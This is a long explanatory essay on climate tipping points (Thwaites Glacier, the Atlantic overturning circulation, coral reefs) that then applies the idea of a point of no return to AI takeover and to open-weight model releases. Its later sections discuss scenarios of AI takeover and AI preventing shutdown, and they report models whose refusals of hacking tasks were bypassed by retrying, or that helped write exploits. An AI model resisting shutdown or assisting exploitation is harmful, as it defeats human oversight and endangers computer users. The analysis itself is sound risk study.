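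The same group, van den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues (2026), then added warming in *The effect of the present-day imbalance on schematic and climate forced simulations*. In their simplified experiments, Thwaites did not collapse before about 2100 unless the nearby ocean warmed by more than 2°C. Each further increase in warming brought the collapse forward by less, but kept raising the peak rate of sea level rise. The model may overstate the ice's stability, because it lets the front of an ice shelf retreat only by thinning and leaves out sudden break-up.

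All of these runs keep the ocean at least as warm as it is now. Testing whether the loss is committed requires runs with a cooler ocean. In *Thwaites Glacier loses ice even without ocean melting*, Williams, Trevers and colleagues (2026) removed all melting by the ocean for 150 years in three ice-sheet models, a larger change than any real policy could achieve. Pine Island Glacier thickened and advanced to the sea-floor ridge where it had rested before the 1940s. Thwaites kept losing ice, though more and more slowly.

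Both glaciers began to retreat in the middle of the twentieth century, when they came loose from high points on the sea floor. A natural spell of warm water in the 1940s may have started this. It is unclear how much of today's loss is a delayed response to that spell and how much comes from the warm water of recent decades, which human emissions may have caused. The experiment shows that the delayed response accounts for at least a substantial part of the loss from Thwaites. Williams and colleagues conclude that cooling the ocean cannot restore the ice Thwaites has already lost, and that some further sea-level rise is unavoidable. They add that this does not imply a commitment to irreversible retreat in the future.

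Cooling is less effective if it follows severe warming. *Intense Ocean Warming, Even If Temporary, Could Trigger Major Antarctic Ice Loss* (International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, 2026) summarises simulations in which warm water reached the cavities beneath all of Antarctica's ice shelves and was then removed. The ocean could recover within a few decades, but 14 major ice streams continued to retreat for centuries.

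On this evidence, West Antarctica is probably close to its threshold or already past it, and Thwaites will keep losing ice for a long time whatever people do. The collapse that would raise sea level by four metres has not been shown to be committed. Chandler and colleagues themselves say that tipping might not yet be inevitable.

But the available interventions are much weaker than switching off the ocean's heat, so commitment comes earlier. They also take effect slowly, because deep water around Antarctica lags behind the surface. In one climate model that Chandler and colleagues consulted, water at the relevant depths took 150 to 200 years to adjust to cooling. If that is right, a decision to cool the planet would have to come a century or more before the ice needed cooler water. Nobody could identify that date from satellite records, because slow retreat may look the same before and after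 commitment.

### Adapting to a loss that nobody can stop

If West Antarctica's collapse becomes unavoidable, the models suggest it would be slow. In simulations by Chandler and colleagues, the fastest bursts of ice loss raised sea level by about 20 centimetres per century. In simulations published by Van Den Akker and colleagues in 2025, sea level rose about 3 millimetres a year during the fast phase, or 30 centimetres per century. Four metres of sea level rise would take 2,000 years at the lower rate and about 1,300 at the higher one.

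These may be underestimates. PIK's *Scientists say next few years vital* (2025), the press release for Chandler's study, says the four metres would arrive over hundreds of years, while the study says the full retreat could take millennia. It also warns that further warming, or processes missing from the model, could shorten that time drastically. One such process is the collapse of tall ice cliffs under their own weight after the ice shelves in front of them break up, and scientists still disagree about how much that would matter.

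The rate of sea-level rise matters a great deal for a coastal town. Suppose a port needs thirty years to plan, pay for and build each extra metre of sea wall. If the sea rises 30 centimetres per century, each metre lasts more than 300 years, and the port can easily keep up. At 1.5 metres per century, each metre lasts 67 years, and the port spends nearly half its time building. West Antarctica is only one contributor, so the wall must also keep pace with the rise caused by Greenland, mountain glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater.

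Even if the sea rises slowly, some places will cope much better than others. A rich port with a short waterfront can probably defend itself against the first metre or two. A poor river delta has a far longer shore to protect and less money for each kilometre of it, and on a low coral island the sea can come up through the ground behind the wall. At four metres, even the port would lie well below sea level, and it would have to pump out its rivers and rely on a wall that must never fail. Smithsonian Magazine's *Rapid Melting of West Antarctic Ice Shelves Is Unavoidable, Study Finds* quotes Naughten as saying that coastal communities "will either have to build around or be abandoned". A delay of several centuries lets people abandon a place gradually, by no longer replacing its buildings as they wear out, but it doesn't save the place.

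Harm also occurs during the delay. Greenland alone has contributed more than a fifth of the rise in sea level since 2002, according to Bochow and colleagues, although its ice sheet may be centuries from commitment. Losing 3% of Antarctica's ice would raise the sea by about 1.7 metres. The glaciologist Ted Scambos, also quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, expects people alive today to see a significant increase in sea-level rise. The first serious harm may well come before commitment, and a town that waits for proof that the ice sheet is lost could flood while scientists still disagree.

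The delay also means that most of the harm would fall on people born too late to prevent it. Torsten Albrecht, a co-author of both Antarctic studies, told PIK that continued emissions could lock the ice sheet into long-term loss within the coming decades. The people deciding on those emissions would see only the first few centimetres of sea-level rise. If the four metres then took 2,000 years, about eighty generations would live with a rising sea. Most of them would understand what was happening but be unable to stop it, because regrowing the ice would require an ocean much colder than today's for thousands of years.

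Later generations could still affect how fast the sea rises. In simulations by van den Akker and colleagues, a cooler ocean lowers the maximum rate of sea-level rise. Northumbria University quotes a scientist who worked on the Amundsen Sea study as saying that a slower rise is easier to adapt to, even if nobody can stop it. For the port, emission cuts made after commitment could mean adding a metre of wall every 300 years instead of every 67.

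## The Atlantic overturning circulation and warm-water coral reefs

Some tipping elements change much faster than ice sheets. Ocean currents can change within decades, and a coral can die in one hot summer.

The Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the seas around Greenland, the water releases heat to the air, which helps keep north-western Europe mild. It then sinks and flows back south at depth. Oceanographers measure the flow in sverdrups (a million cubic metres per second). In the climate models below, the flow was between 14 and 26 sverdrups in the late twentieth century.

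### The salt feedback

Cold water is denser than warm water, and salty water is denser than fresh. Water in the far North Atlantic sinks because it is both cold and salty. But rain and snow add more water there than evaporation removes, so the surface would become fresher if the current did not keep bringing salt from the south.

Suppose that warming slows the current slightly:

1. Less salty water arrives from the subtropics.
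2. Rain and melting ice dilute the northern surface more than before.
3. The fresher surface water is lighter, so less of it sinks.
4. The current slows further and brings even less salt.

A second feedback operates where the water sinks. In winter, cold air chills the surface water until it mixes with the water far below, and this mixing carries away fresh water from rain. If the mixing stops, fresh water collects in a light surface layer that makes it harder for mixing to start again. But a slower current also brings less heat north, which makes the water there colder and denser and so works against a collapse.

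In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed that such a current can have two stable states. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the temperature difference between north and south would by itself drive a flow of 20, and that fresh water in the north reduces this by s. The flow is then q = 20 − s. Rain supplies fresh water at a rate F, but a faster current flushes more of it away, so s = F/q. Putting the two together gives

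q = 20 − F/q

If F is 64, two flows satisfy this equation, 16 and 4. In the picture of the ball, 16 is the valley floor and 4 is the ridge. If a run of mild winters cuts the flow to 10, s is 6.4, which allows a flow of 13.6, so the current recovers. If the flow falls to 3, s is more than 20 and the current stops. When F rises to 96, the valley is at 12 and the ridge at 8. When F reaches 100, they merge at a flow of 10, so a current can be at its threshold after losing only half its strength. If F rises above 100, no strong current can sustain itself.

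### Shutdown after 2100

Most climate projections end in 2100. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 sets of projections, from ten models, that extended to 2300 or 2500. Nine of the models simulated a high-emission scenario, and in all nine the northern sinking shut down, leaving a flow of 1 to 6 sverdrups.

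In the projections, deep mixing failed first, around the middle of this century. The ocean lost less heat to the warmer air, so the surface water stayed lighter and mixed less. The salt feedback then drove the rest of the shutdown. The shutdown took 50 to 100 years, so a projection that stopped in 2100 could end with the current still flowing but on its way to collapse.

Drijfhout and colleagues treat the end of deep mixing as the tipping point, after which the current would need centuries to recover, if it recovered at all. The high-emission runs cannot show whether strong emission cuts could still have prevented a shutdown, because that scenario includes none. The low-emission runs are a better test, since the pressure on the current begins to fall around 2050. The current avoided a shutdown in seven of the nine. In one of the other two, it declined almost exactly as it did under high emissions,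 so in that model the shutdown was committed before 2050, perhaps as early as the beginning of the century.

Chance also matters near the threshold. In 14 runs of an intermediate scenario in one model, each with slightly different starting conditions, the current shut down in two and recovered in the other 12. Observers in that world could not have identified a date of commitment from emissions alone.

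Europe might feel the effects well before the overturning stops. Drijfhout and colleagues cite earlier work in which a loss of deep mixing south of Greenland by 2050 rapidly cools the northern Atlantic and affects temperatures in Europe, even without a full shutdown. The first serious harm could therefore come at about the same time as commitment. After a full shutdown, the ocean north of 45°N releases less than a fifth as much heat to the air as today. With low emissions, this would cool the region strongly, and spreading sea ice would cool it further. With high emissions, greenhouse warming could outweigh the cooling.

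In every extended run where the flow had fallen below about 10 sverdrups by 2100, it later shut down. If the same rule holds for models that stop in 2100, the flow is heading for a shutdown in 70% of all the models under high emissions, 37% under intermediate emissions and 25% under low emissions. These figures come from Drijfhout (2025), *Corrigendum*, which replaced slightly lower ones in the original conclusion. They are shares of models, not the odds for the real ocean. The models leave out the growing meltwater from Greenland, and Stefan Rahmstorf, a co-author, told PIK that this may make them underestimate the risk. The models also seem too sensitive to haze, which could make them overestimate it.

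### Collapse caused by fast warming

A waiter can carry a full cup of soup across a room if he walks slowly, but he will spill it within a metre if he sets off too fast. The ocean may respond to warming in a similar way. van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide in a climate model to about four times its pre-industrial level at three different speeds:

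| Yearly rise in carbon dioxide | What happened to the current |
|---|---|
| 0.5 parts per million | Still strong at 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 parts per million | Began to collapse at 2.0°C |
| 5 parts per million | Began to collapse at 2.0°C |

Carbon dioxide is now rising by about 2.6 parts per million a year.

When warming was fast, the surface water became lighter before the deep ocean did, so it no longer sank. When warming was slow, surface and deep water became lighter together. More evaporation also made the Atlantic saltier, and retreating sea ice exposed more of the ocean to cold air. Both changes strengthened the sinking.

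The usual estimate of the Atlantic overturning circulation's threshold is 4°C of warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C, but van Westen and colleagues argue that the speed of warming matters more. If they are right, the current may have no fixed threshold in degrees. The inverse-square law would then be a poor guide, because it depends on how far the pressure is above a fixed level. Slower emissions could also help save the current, even if the planet eventually warmed just as much.

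The team also looked at more realistic scenarios. Under high emissions, the collapse began around 2060, at 2.8°C of warming. Under intermediate emissions, it began around 2110, at 2.2°C, although greenhouse gas concentrations had stopped rising by 2100. Holding concentrations steady from then on therefore did not prevent the collapse, but the team did not test whether removing carbon dioxide would have. Under low emissions, the current recovered.

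In the runs where the circulation collapsed, the supply of newly sunk water fell almost to zero about a century before the flow dropped below 5 sverdrups. The current was very weak from 2200 until the runs ended in 2500, and the paper describes the climate effects over those 300 years as considerable. People in Europe would presumably notice some effects while the circulation was still declining, though the experiment does not establish when the first would appear.

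These dates depend on a large correction to the model. Many climate models make the current too stable, so the team added 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water to the North Atlantic. In this model, about 0.5 sverdrups, roughly 65 times the rate at which Greenland is now melting, is enough to cause a collapse without any warming. With only 0.18 sverdrups added, the current recovered under intermediate emissions. The effect of speed is physically plausible, but the dates could easily be wrong by decades.

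### Why the current might persist

A few months before Drijfhout's paper, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*. They examined 34 models in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled and stayed at that level for 150 years, and seven models in which 0.3 sverdrups of fresh water poured into the North Atlantic for at least a century. The current weakened in every model but never stopped completely.

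Strong westerly winds around Antarctica pull deep water up to the surface, and an equal amount must sink somewhere else. Sinking in the Atlantic could stop completely only if enough water sank in the Pacific instead. A Pacific circulation did develop in almost all of the models, but it was too weak to replace all of the Atlantic sinking, so some of it continued.

In the experiments with quadrupled carbon dioxide, a complete collapse never became unavoidable. The flow levelled off within 90 years, after losing between 20% and 81% of its strength, so most of any harm to Europe from the weakening would have occurred by then. Baker and colleagues conclude that a fall below 6 sverdrups this century is unlikely, though Baker told Scientific American that it is not impossible.

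Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the two groups define collapse differently. Baker and colleagues looked mainly for a current that fell to zero or reversed, while Drijfhout and colleagues looked for an end to the deep northern sinking and allowed a shallow, wind-driven flow to remain. Drijfhout and colleagues regard their results as consistent with Baker's. Rahmstorf, blogging as Stefan (2025), thought the title and press releases of Baker's paper were confusing (*How will media report on this new AMOC study?*). A farmer in Ireland would care more about how much heat the remaining flow still brought than about whether it was zero or 4 sverdrups.

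The groups do differ about the danger this century, and so do studies that try to identify the most realistic models. Under an intermediate scenario, the models range from a 5% strengthening of the current to a 69% weakening by 2100, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026). Valentin Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to models that match the observed temperature and saltiness of the Atlantic's surface, which narrowed the estimate to a weakening of 43% to 59%, as Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* reports. But Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* describes a study that also used observations and projected much less weakening. Laura Jackson of the UK's Met Office, a co-author of Baker's paper, told Live Science that it is still an open question which projections are most likely.

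It is also unclear whether a collapse would last. Ta Nea's *Κατάρρευση-σοκ* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, summarises a study led by Da Nian at PIK, which found that a collapse at today's carbon dioxide level would probably be permanent. The Southern Ocean would start to release carbon instead of absorbing it, adding as much as 0.27°C of warming. But van Westen and colleagues do not rule out that the collapsed current in their study would recover after 2500.

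### Recognizing a collapse

Continuous measurements of the current began only in 2004. The estimated decline since then is 0.8 sverdrups per decade, but the current varies so much from year to year that this trend is barely distinguishable from chance. Deep mixing has also weakened over the last five to ten years, which could be natural variation or the start of the decline in Drijfhout's models.

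In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen tried to estimate when the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse, using statistical warning signs in sea surface temperatures. Their estimate was 2057, with a range from 2025 to 2095. Smolders (2024) points out that it rests on many assumptions.

Other researchers look for physical signs. In a detailed ocean simulation with slowly increasing fresh water, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the Gulf Stream's path shifted abruptly 25 years before the overturning circulation collapsed. Under real, faster warming, that lead time could shrink to "almost nothing", the climate scientist Maya Ben-Yami says in Live Science's *Early warning indicator hidden within the Gulf Stream could signal the collapse*. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC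 instability*, examined the boundary between recovery and collapse. Near it, the circulation tended to recover if exchanges of heat and fresh water with the air made the surface water denser, and to collapse if they made it lighter.

If such a sign appeared only after commitment, but the flow took another 50 to 100 years to stop, governments would still have time to insulate houses, breed hardier crops and arrange to import more food. They would have much more trouble replacing lost farmland, because a collapse could more than halve the area suitable for growing wheat and maize, according to Live Science, and most countries would be looking for food at the same time.

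### Heat and recovery on coral reefs

A reef-building coral is a colony of small animals with algae living inside their tissue. The algae turn sunlight into sugar and supply most of the coral's food. If the water stays too warm for several weeks, the algae begin to produce harmful forms of oxygen, and the coral expels the algae. Its white skeleton then shows through the clear tissue, which is why people call this bleaching. A bleached coral is still alive and can take in algae again if the water soon cools, but otherwise it starves.

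The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measures heat stress in degree heating weeks. Four weeks at 1°C above the water's normal summer peak equals four degree heating weeks, at which point significant bleaching is likely. Four weeks at 2°C above the peak equals eight, and many corals then die.

Whether the reef survives depends on how soon the next heatwave comes. Suppose living coral covers 40% of a reef, each severe bleaching kills half of it, and the survivors take ten years to double. If bleaching comes every 20 years, coral cover falls to 20%, is back at 40% ten years later, and stays there for another decade. If bleaching comes every five years, cover falls to 20%, recovers to 28%, falls to 14%, and recovers to 20%. The fourth bleaching, fifteen years after the first, leaves living coral on about 7% of the reef.

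The threshold for this reef is one severe bleaching every ten years, and a small amount of extra warming could push the reef past it by making heatwaves more frequent. Feedbacks also make recovery harder, because seaweed spreads over the dead coral and leaves young corals nowhere to settle, while the few surviving adults produce fewer young. In 2018, Terry Hughes and colleagues reported that the typical gap between severe bleachings on 100 reefs had fallen from more than 25 years in the early 1980s to about six, which is less than the ten years or more that even fast-growing corals usually need to recover.

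### Whether reefs have passed the point of no return

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts the tipping point for warm-water reefs at 1.2°C of global warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C. Since 2023, heat strong enough to cause bleaching has reached more than four-fifths of the world's reef area. The report concludes that reefs are already crossing their tipping point and that widespread dieback has begun.

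Some reef scientists think this goes too far. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted that reefs are in decline but pointed to evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs could remain viable at 2°C. He also worried that people might give up on reefs. His view is partly supported by the recovery of the northern and central Great Barrier Reef, where coral cover in 2022 was the highest in 36 years of monitoring, despite four mass bleachings in seven years. However, much of the new growth was fast-growing coral that is especially vulnerable to heat, and by 2025 cover had dropped sharply again.

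The report predicts that some refuges will survive, but argues that reefs will not last on any meaningful scale unless warming returns to 1.2°C and eventually to 1°C or less. Adaptation might raise the threshold, but corals adapt over generations, and on many reefs the next heatwave arrives before a new generation has matured. Mumby's evidence is a good reason to doubt that one temperature applies to every reef, but a weaker reason to expect most reefs to survive.

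A return below the threshold within a few decades could still save many reefs. But even if the world reached net-zero greenhouse gas emissions tomorrow, cooling from 1.4 to 1.2°C would take 50 to 67 years at the rate that Schleussner and colleagues expect. So if the threshold is 1.2°C, the central estimate, the loss of most reefs is probably already committed, unless people can cool the water much faster. If the threshold is 1.5°C, there may still be a little time to prevent that loss.

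Local action might still save particular reefs even if most are lost. Cutting pollution and protecting the fish that eat seaweed help a reef recover between heatwaves, and managers can concentrate on reefs in cooler water. Villages that depend on reef fish need another source of food and income fairly soon, because the fish decline as the coral dies and breaks up. They may have longer to replace the reef's protection against waves, since a dead reef can take years or decades to erode.

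### Three climate timescales

The estimates below are rough, and the entries for the Atlantic apply only if the current does collapse:

| | West Antarctic ice sheet | Atlantic circulation | Warm-water coral reefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between threshold and commitment | Possibly centuries | Unknown, perhaps decades | A few decades at most |
| First serious harm | Possibly before commitment, from rising seas | Around commitment or some decades later | Before commitment |
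| Time from commitment to near-completion | More than a thousand years | About 50 to 100 years | Probably a few decades |
| Likely recognition | Possibly long after commitment | Possibly only once the decline is well under way | During the harm |

Coral reefs show that realization can be rapid in climate systems as well as in AI. Recognition, commitment and harm all occur within a few decades, and dead coral is visible while scientists still debate whether the threshold has been crossed. If a government waits for that debate to end before helping a fishing village, the fish may already be gone.

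## What a point of no return means for AI

People who want to work on AI risk often ask how soon an AI might take over the world, since a six-year degree is of little use if the takeover comes in four. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that they should plan around an earlier date, the point of no return. He defines this as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. The takeover itself, with an AI giving orders and monopolising force, might come years later.

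The earlier date marks commitment and the later one realization. But Hansen defined the point of no return as a state of the climate, whereas Kokotajlo defines it by what a particular group of people can still do.

### Three ways to be too late

In Kokotajlo's first example, a company has built an AI agent that surpasses people at almost everything, but has not yet released it. Nobody knows how to align the agent, that is, how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Rivals will soon build and release their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The company could then oppose the rivals' agents only with its own unaligned one. Commitment comes when it is too late to persuade the rivals or solve alignment, while the first agent is still unreleased. Realization is the conquest that follows the release. Kokotajlo allows that the conquest might take years,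 though other takeover scenarios are much faster.

In the second example, no single system is very powerful, but many narrow AIs, each good at a limited range of tasks, have spread through the economy. They improve faster than the methods for keeping them safe, but they make so much money that political opposition to a slowdown prevents one. Commitment comes when that opposition grows too strong to overcome. Probably nobody would notice, because the last year in which a campaign for a slowdown could have succeeded would look much like the year after. Kokotajlo doesn't say what form the harm takes. Presumably it comes when more capable systems act on goals that nobody intended, perhaps years later.

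In the third, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but political factions have used it so heavily that no government or AI company will take the risks of AI seriously. Realization then has two parts. The first is the ruin of public debate, a serious harm in itself, which happens before commitment or along with it. The second is the catastrophe, which comes later, once someone builds an AI capable of causing it.

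In the third example, the dangerous system does not yet exist at the time of commitment, whereas the ice that will raise the sea is already there and scientists can measure it. This makes the third example the easiest to doubt. It assumes that people will not respond to a danger they haven't seen yet, but they might change their minds when they see it. Even bitter political factions sometimes agree in an emergency. To prevent such agreement, the tools would probably have to be far more persuasive than anything that merely builds a large conspiracy movement.

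Economic statistics might not show that any of these dates had passed. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. At that price it replaces few workers, so growth barely changes, but it is clever enough to convince a government that its safeguards are sufficient. He adds that the point of no return could also coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

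His historical comparison is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, he argues, it was fairly clear that Europeans would dominate and that other peoples could do little about it, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. The comparison supports his view that growth is a poor sign of commitment. It is less helpful as an example of a long delay before harm, because Cortés conquered Mexico in two years and the people living there suffered from it long before the Industrial Revolution.

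### Ord's asteroid

Kokotajlo supports his definition with a remark by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's long-term future. Ord made the remark in a podcast interview, *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), while explaining his estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity will not get through this century with its potential intact.

Climate change complicates such an estimate because its effects can be delayed. If warming in this century made the collapse of civilization unavoidable, but the collapse came in 2300, it is unclear which century's risk should include it. Ord counts it in this century, because he thinks people should focus on the time when they can still do something. He thus used delayed climate effects as his model for dating a catastrophe, and Kokotajlo later applied the idea to AI.

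Ord gave the example of an asteroid. The critical time is the last moment when people could launch a programme to deflect it or begin to store enough food to survive the impact. On Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe happens at that moment, when humanity loses its potential, even if nobody has died yet.

This is a sensible way to assign risks to centuries. It is less suitable for deciding what to do after the point of no return, because it treats the catastrophe as over before most of its victims have been harmed. A government that learned in 2100 that a collapse in 2300 was unavoidable could still make people's lives better or worse during the two centuries in between.

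The asteroid also has more than one critical time. Deflecting it might take decades of preparation, while storing food might take only a few years. Ord says in the same interview that none of the known deflection methods would work on an asteroid ten kilometres across, which has a thousand times the mass of one a tenth as wide. So with present technology it is always too late to deflect such an asteroid, even if there is still time to store food. The two measures also prevent different things, since storing food does not stop the impact. Anyone giving a date of commitment therefore needs to state the outcome as well as the interventions considered.

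### The falling ball

Zack M. Davis, commenting on *The date of AI Takeover*, thought Kokotajlo had overlooked this dependence. He asked at what point nobody can stop a falling one-kilogram ball from hitting the ground. The answer depends on what is available to stop it.

Suppose the only tool is a net. Each second, the ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-metres per second). A net that can absorb 19.6 units will catch it during the first two seconds, and one that can absorb 49 units will catch it during the first five. (Davis writes of force, but his formula works for momentum.) The point of no return depends on the strength of the net, so it makes no sense to find that point first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

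Davis also doubted that the point of no return would have one identifiable date. An AI takeover is a physical event that happens on a particular day, but people lose influence over the future gradually. He argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the loss has already happened. On that view, people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

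Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He replied that he had always meant the point of no return to be relative to a "we", and that he thought most readers knew this. His essay already allowed for a gradual loss over several years, and two months after publishing it he wrote that the point of no return "probably won't literally be a day". He rejected the claim that most of the loss lies in the past, because he measures it against the influence people have now, which excludes whatever the Greeks lost.

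This answers Davis's argument about the past but creates another problem. Suppose a group's influence halves every year, and the point of no return comes when the group has lost 90% of its present influence. In 2030 the group would expect to reach that point a little over three years later, in 2033. In 2033 it would measure from its lower level of influence and expect to reach the point in 2036. The date keeps moving later, so the group never reaches the point of no return, although by 2040 it has only about a thousandth of the influence it had in 2030.

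If influence instead stays level until 2037 and then drops by 95% within a few months, everyone who measures before then will get the same date. A single point of no return is therefore useful if most of the loss happens at once. That is plausible in Kokotajlo's first example, where the rivals' release is a fairly definite deadline, but much less so in his second, where political opposition builds over years. So Davis's objection is strongest against the slow scenarios.

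Kokotajlo seems to have moved further in his direction. In September 2022 he wrote a post titled *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR stands for "point of no return"), which links back to *The date of AI Takeover*.

### Carbon removal and rival companies

Davis's objection applies to climate change too. According to *Climate change and longtermism*, carbon dioxide returns to natural levels only after hundreds of thousands of years, unless people remove it from the air. On current policy, its most likely figure for sea-level rise is 75 centimetres this century and about 10 metres over 10,000 years. How much of those 10 metres is already committed depends on whether the list of interventions includes carbon removal, and at what scale.

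Whether coral reefs are already lost also depends on what people would do to cool the planet. Most reefs are probably lost if people can cool it only as fast as net-zero emissions would. If people also reflected some sunlight back into space, they might cool the water within years and still save many reefs. Two marine biologists could agree on every fact about coral but disagree about whether the loss is committed, because one thinks no government would ever try reflecting sunlight.

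Once they agree on a list, though, much of the rest depends on physics and biology. For the invented ice cap, the fifteen years needed to cool the planet depended on politics and technology, but the last date at which the ice could recover, 2085, depended only on the ice and the temperature. Scientists can study the physical part by running a model with less heat, as Williams and colleagues did for Thwaites.

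For AI, people's choices affect both numbers. Suppose two companies are each about to release a dangerous system, and each would wait another year if it trusted the other to wait. An inspector they both trust could delay the deadline by a year. A false rumour that one company had brought its release forward could move the deadline to next week, whereas rumours don't affect how fast an ice sheet melts.

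The time an intervention needs is also easier to change. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS* examines when it would become too late to negotiate a proposed international agreement on AI. It estimates that the first on-site inspections could take around six months, but that preparation might shorten the time between enactment and proper enforcement to between one and three months. Governments that had trained inspectors in advance could then sign the agreement three to five months later and still enforce it in time. Those months would hardly matter for an ice sheet, but they could decide the outcome if a rival planned to release its AI system within a year.

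Gaps in knowledge make the date of commitment even less certain for AI. Climate scientists know roughly what carbon removal has to achieve, but nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable method of aligning a very capable AI, or whether one exists. A discovery next month could delay commitment by years, and if a promising method turned out not to work, commitment might already have happened. A date of commitment for AI is therefore largely a forecast of what people will learn and decide. It deserves less confidence than a date for an ice sheet, and it may change once people hear it and respond.

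### Political will that may return

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) calls a change in society practically irreversible if no group that wanted to undo it would have the determination, knowledge and means to do so. The change need not be harmful. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would probably kill an enormous number of people. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently changed how great powers think about fighting one another.

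Practical irreversibility differs from commitment, which concerns whether people can still prevent a change. People could have prevented the spread of electricity in 1880, and it became practically irreversible only later. But the test for practical irreversibility also depends on the available tools, as Davis pointed out about commitment. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that advanced AI might let people reverse changes that previously seemed practically irreversible.

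The test is hard to apply when the missing tool is political will. *AI timelines and points of no return* distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. At the hard point, AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. At the soft point, people could still turn them off but lack the geopolitical will, for instance because economies and armies have come to rely on AI. According to the essay, the soft point is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one and will probably come first. As a small example of reluctance to turn AI off, one commenter mentioned that OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users because the public liked it.

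Another commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence can hardly be a point of no return. China's leader might decide that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had to be stopped. Voters in a democracy who had lost their jobs to AI might elect its opponents. The essay's author replied that the soft point meant something more lasting, when no independent will to govern is left.

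Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition helps here because it depends on what a motivated group could do. If a government is merely uninterested in restricting AI, the situation is reversible, since people who do care could campaign, win an election and turn the systems off, however unlikely that seems today. It becomes practically irreversible when no such group could succeed, perhaps because AI companies fund every major party and run the computers on which the ministries depend. The commenter is therefore right about an ordinary lack of will, but the author is right when the lack of will is self-perpetuating. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the inside, because the government does nothing in either.

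Even people who study the question closely change their minds about what governments will do. In 2026 Kokotajlo, by then head of the AI Futures Project, and several co-authors published a plan for delaying superintelligence. By the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, he had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

Political will can also return too late. Suppose voters will turn against AI in three years, and the next election is a year after that. If people could still shut the systems down safely for another ten years, the outcome is not yet committed. If they could do so for only two, it is already committed, even though the voters' indifference is temporary. The invented ice cap had a window of forty years, long enough for ten elections held every four years.

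## Open release of model weights

Once a company has published a model's weights and others have copied them, nobody can get all the copies back. People can date this point of no return almost to the hour, but it is much harder to say how soon any harm will follow, or whether any will.

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a long series of steps, and turns the result into the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A developer finds them through training, which takes a lot of data and computing power. The program that does the arithmetic is relatively short, so anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

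In an open-weight release, the developer puts these numbers on the internet. The Beijing company Moonshot AI did this with its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight is one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes and takes a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. A model with 30 billion weights would take four minutes.

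If Moonshot had discovered a serious danger an hour after publication, it could have deleted the file while few people had a complete copy. By the next morning, deleting it would have achieved very little. Copies also spread in altered forms. Unsloth's *GLM 5.3 GGUF*, for example, is a converted version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A court could order both companies to take down their files, but it could not remove the copies that strangers had already saved to private disks. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government might restrict sales of the chips that run the largest models, which would slow misuse even though the files would still be available.

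Within those hours, it becomes impossible to keep the model from people who want it, but this does not settle whether one of them will cause a disaster.

### What a developer gives up

Customers send their requests to a closed model on computers its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a dangerous answer, ban a customer or withdraw the model. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o and then bring it back because its customers never had the weights. Developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government.

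Some safeguards are in the weights themselves. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training, often easily. AISI's testers had little need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, because it refused a hacking task only occasionally, and a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal. When British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3 together, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

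### Late harm and harm that never comes

A model that is harmless when released can become dangerous later, even if the published file never changes, partly because it becomes easier to run. Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open, which Meta published on 15 October 2026, runs on two powerful desktop computers. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models within a year.

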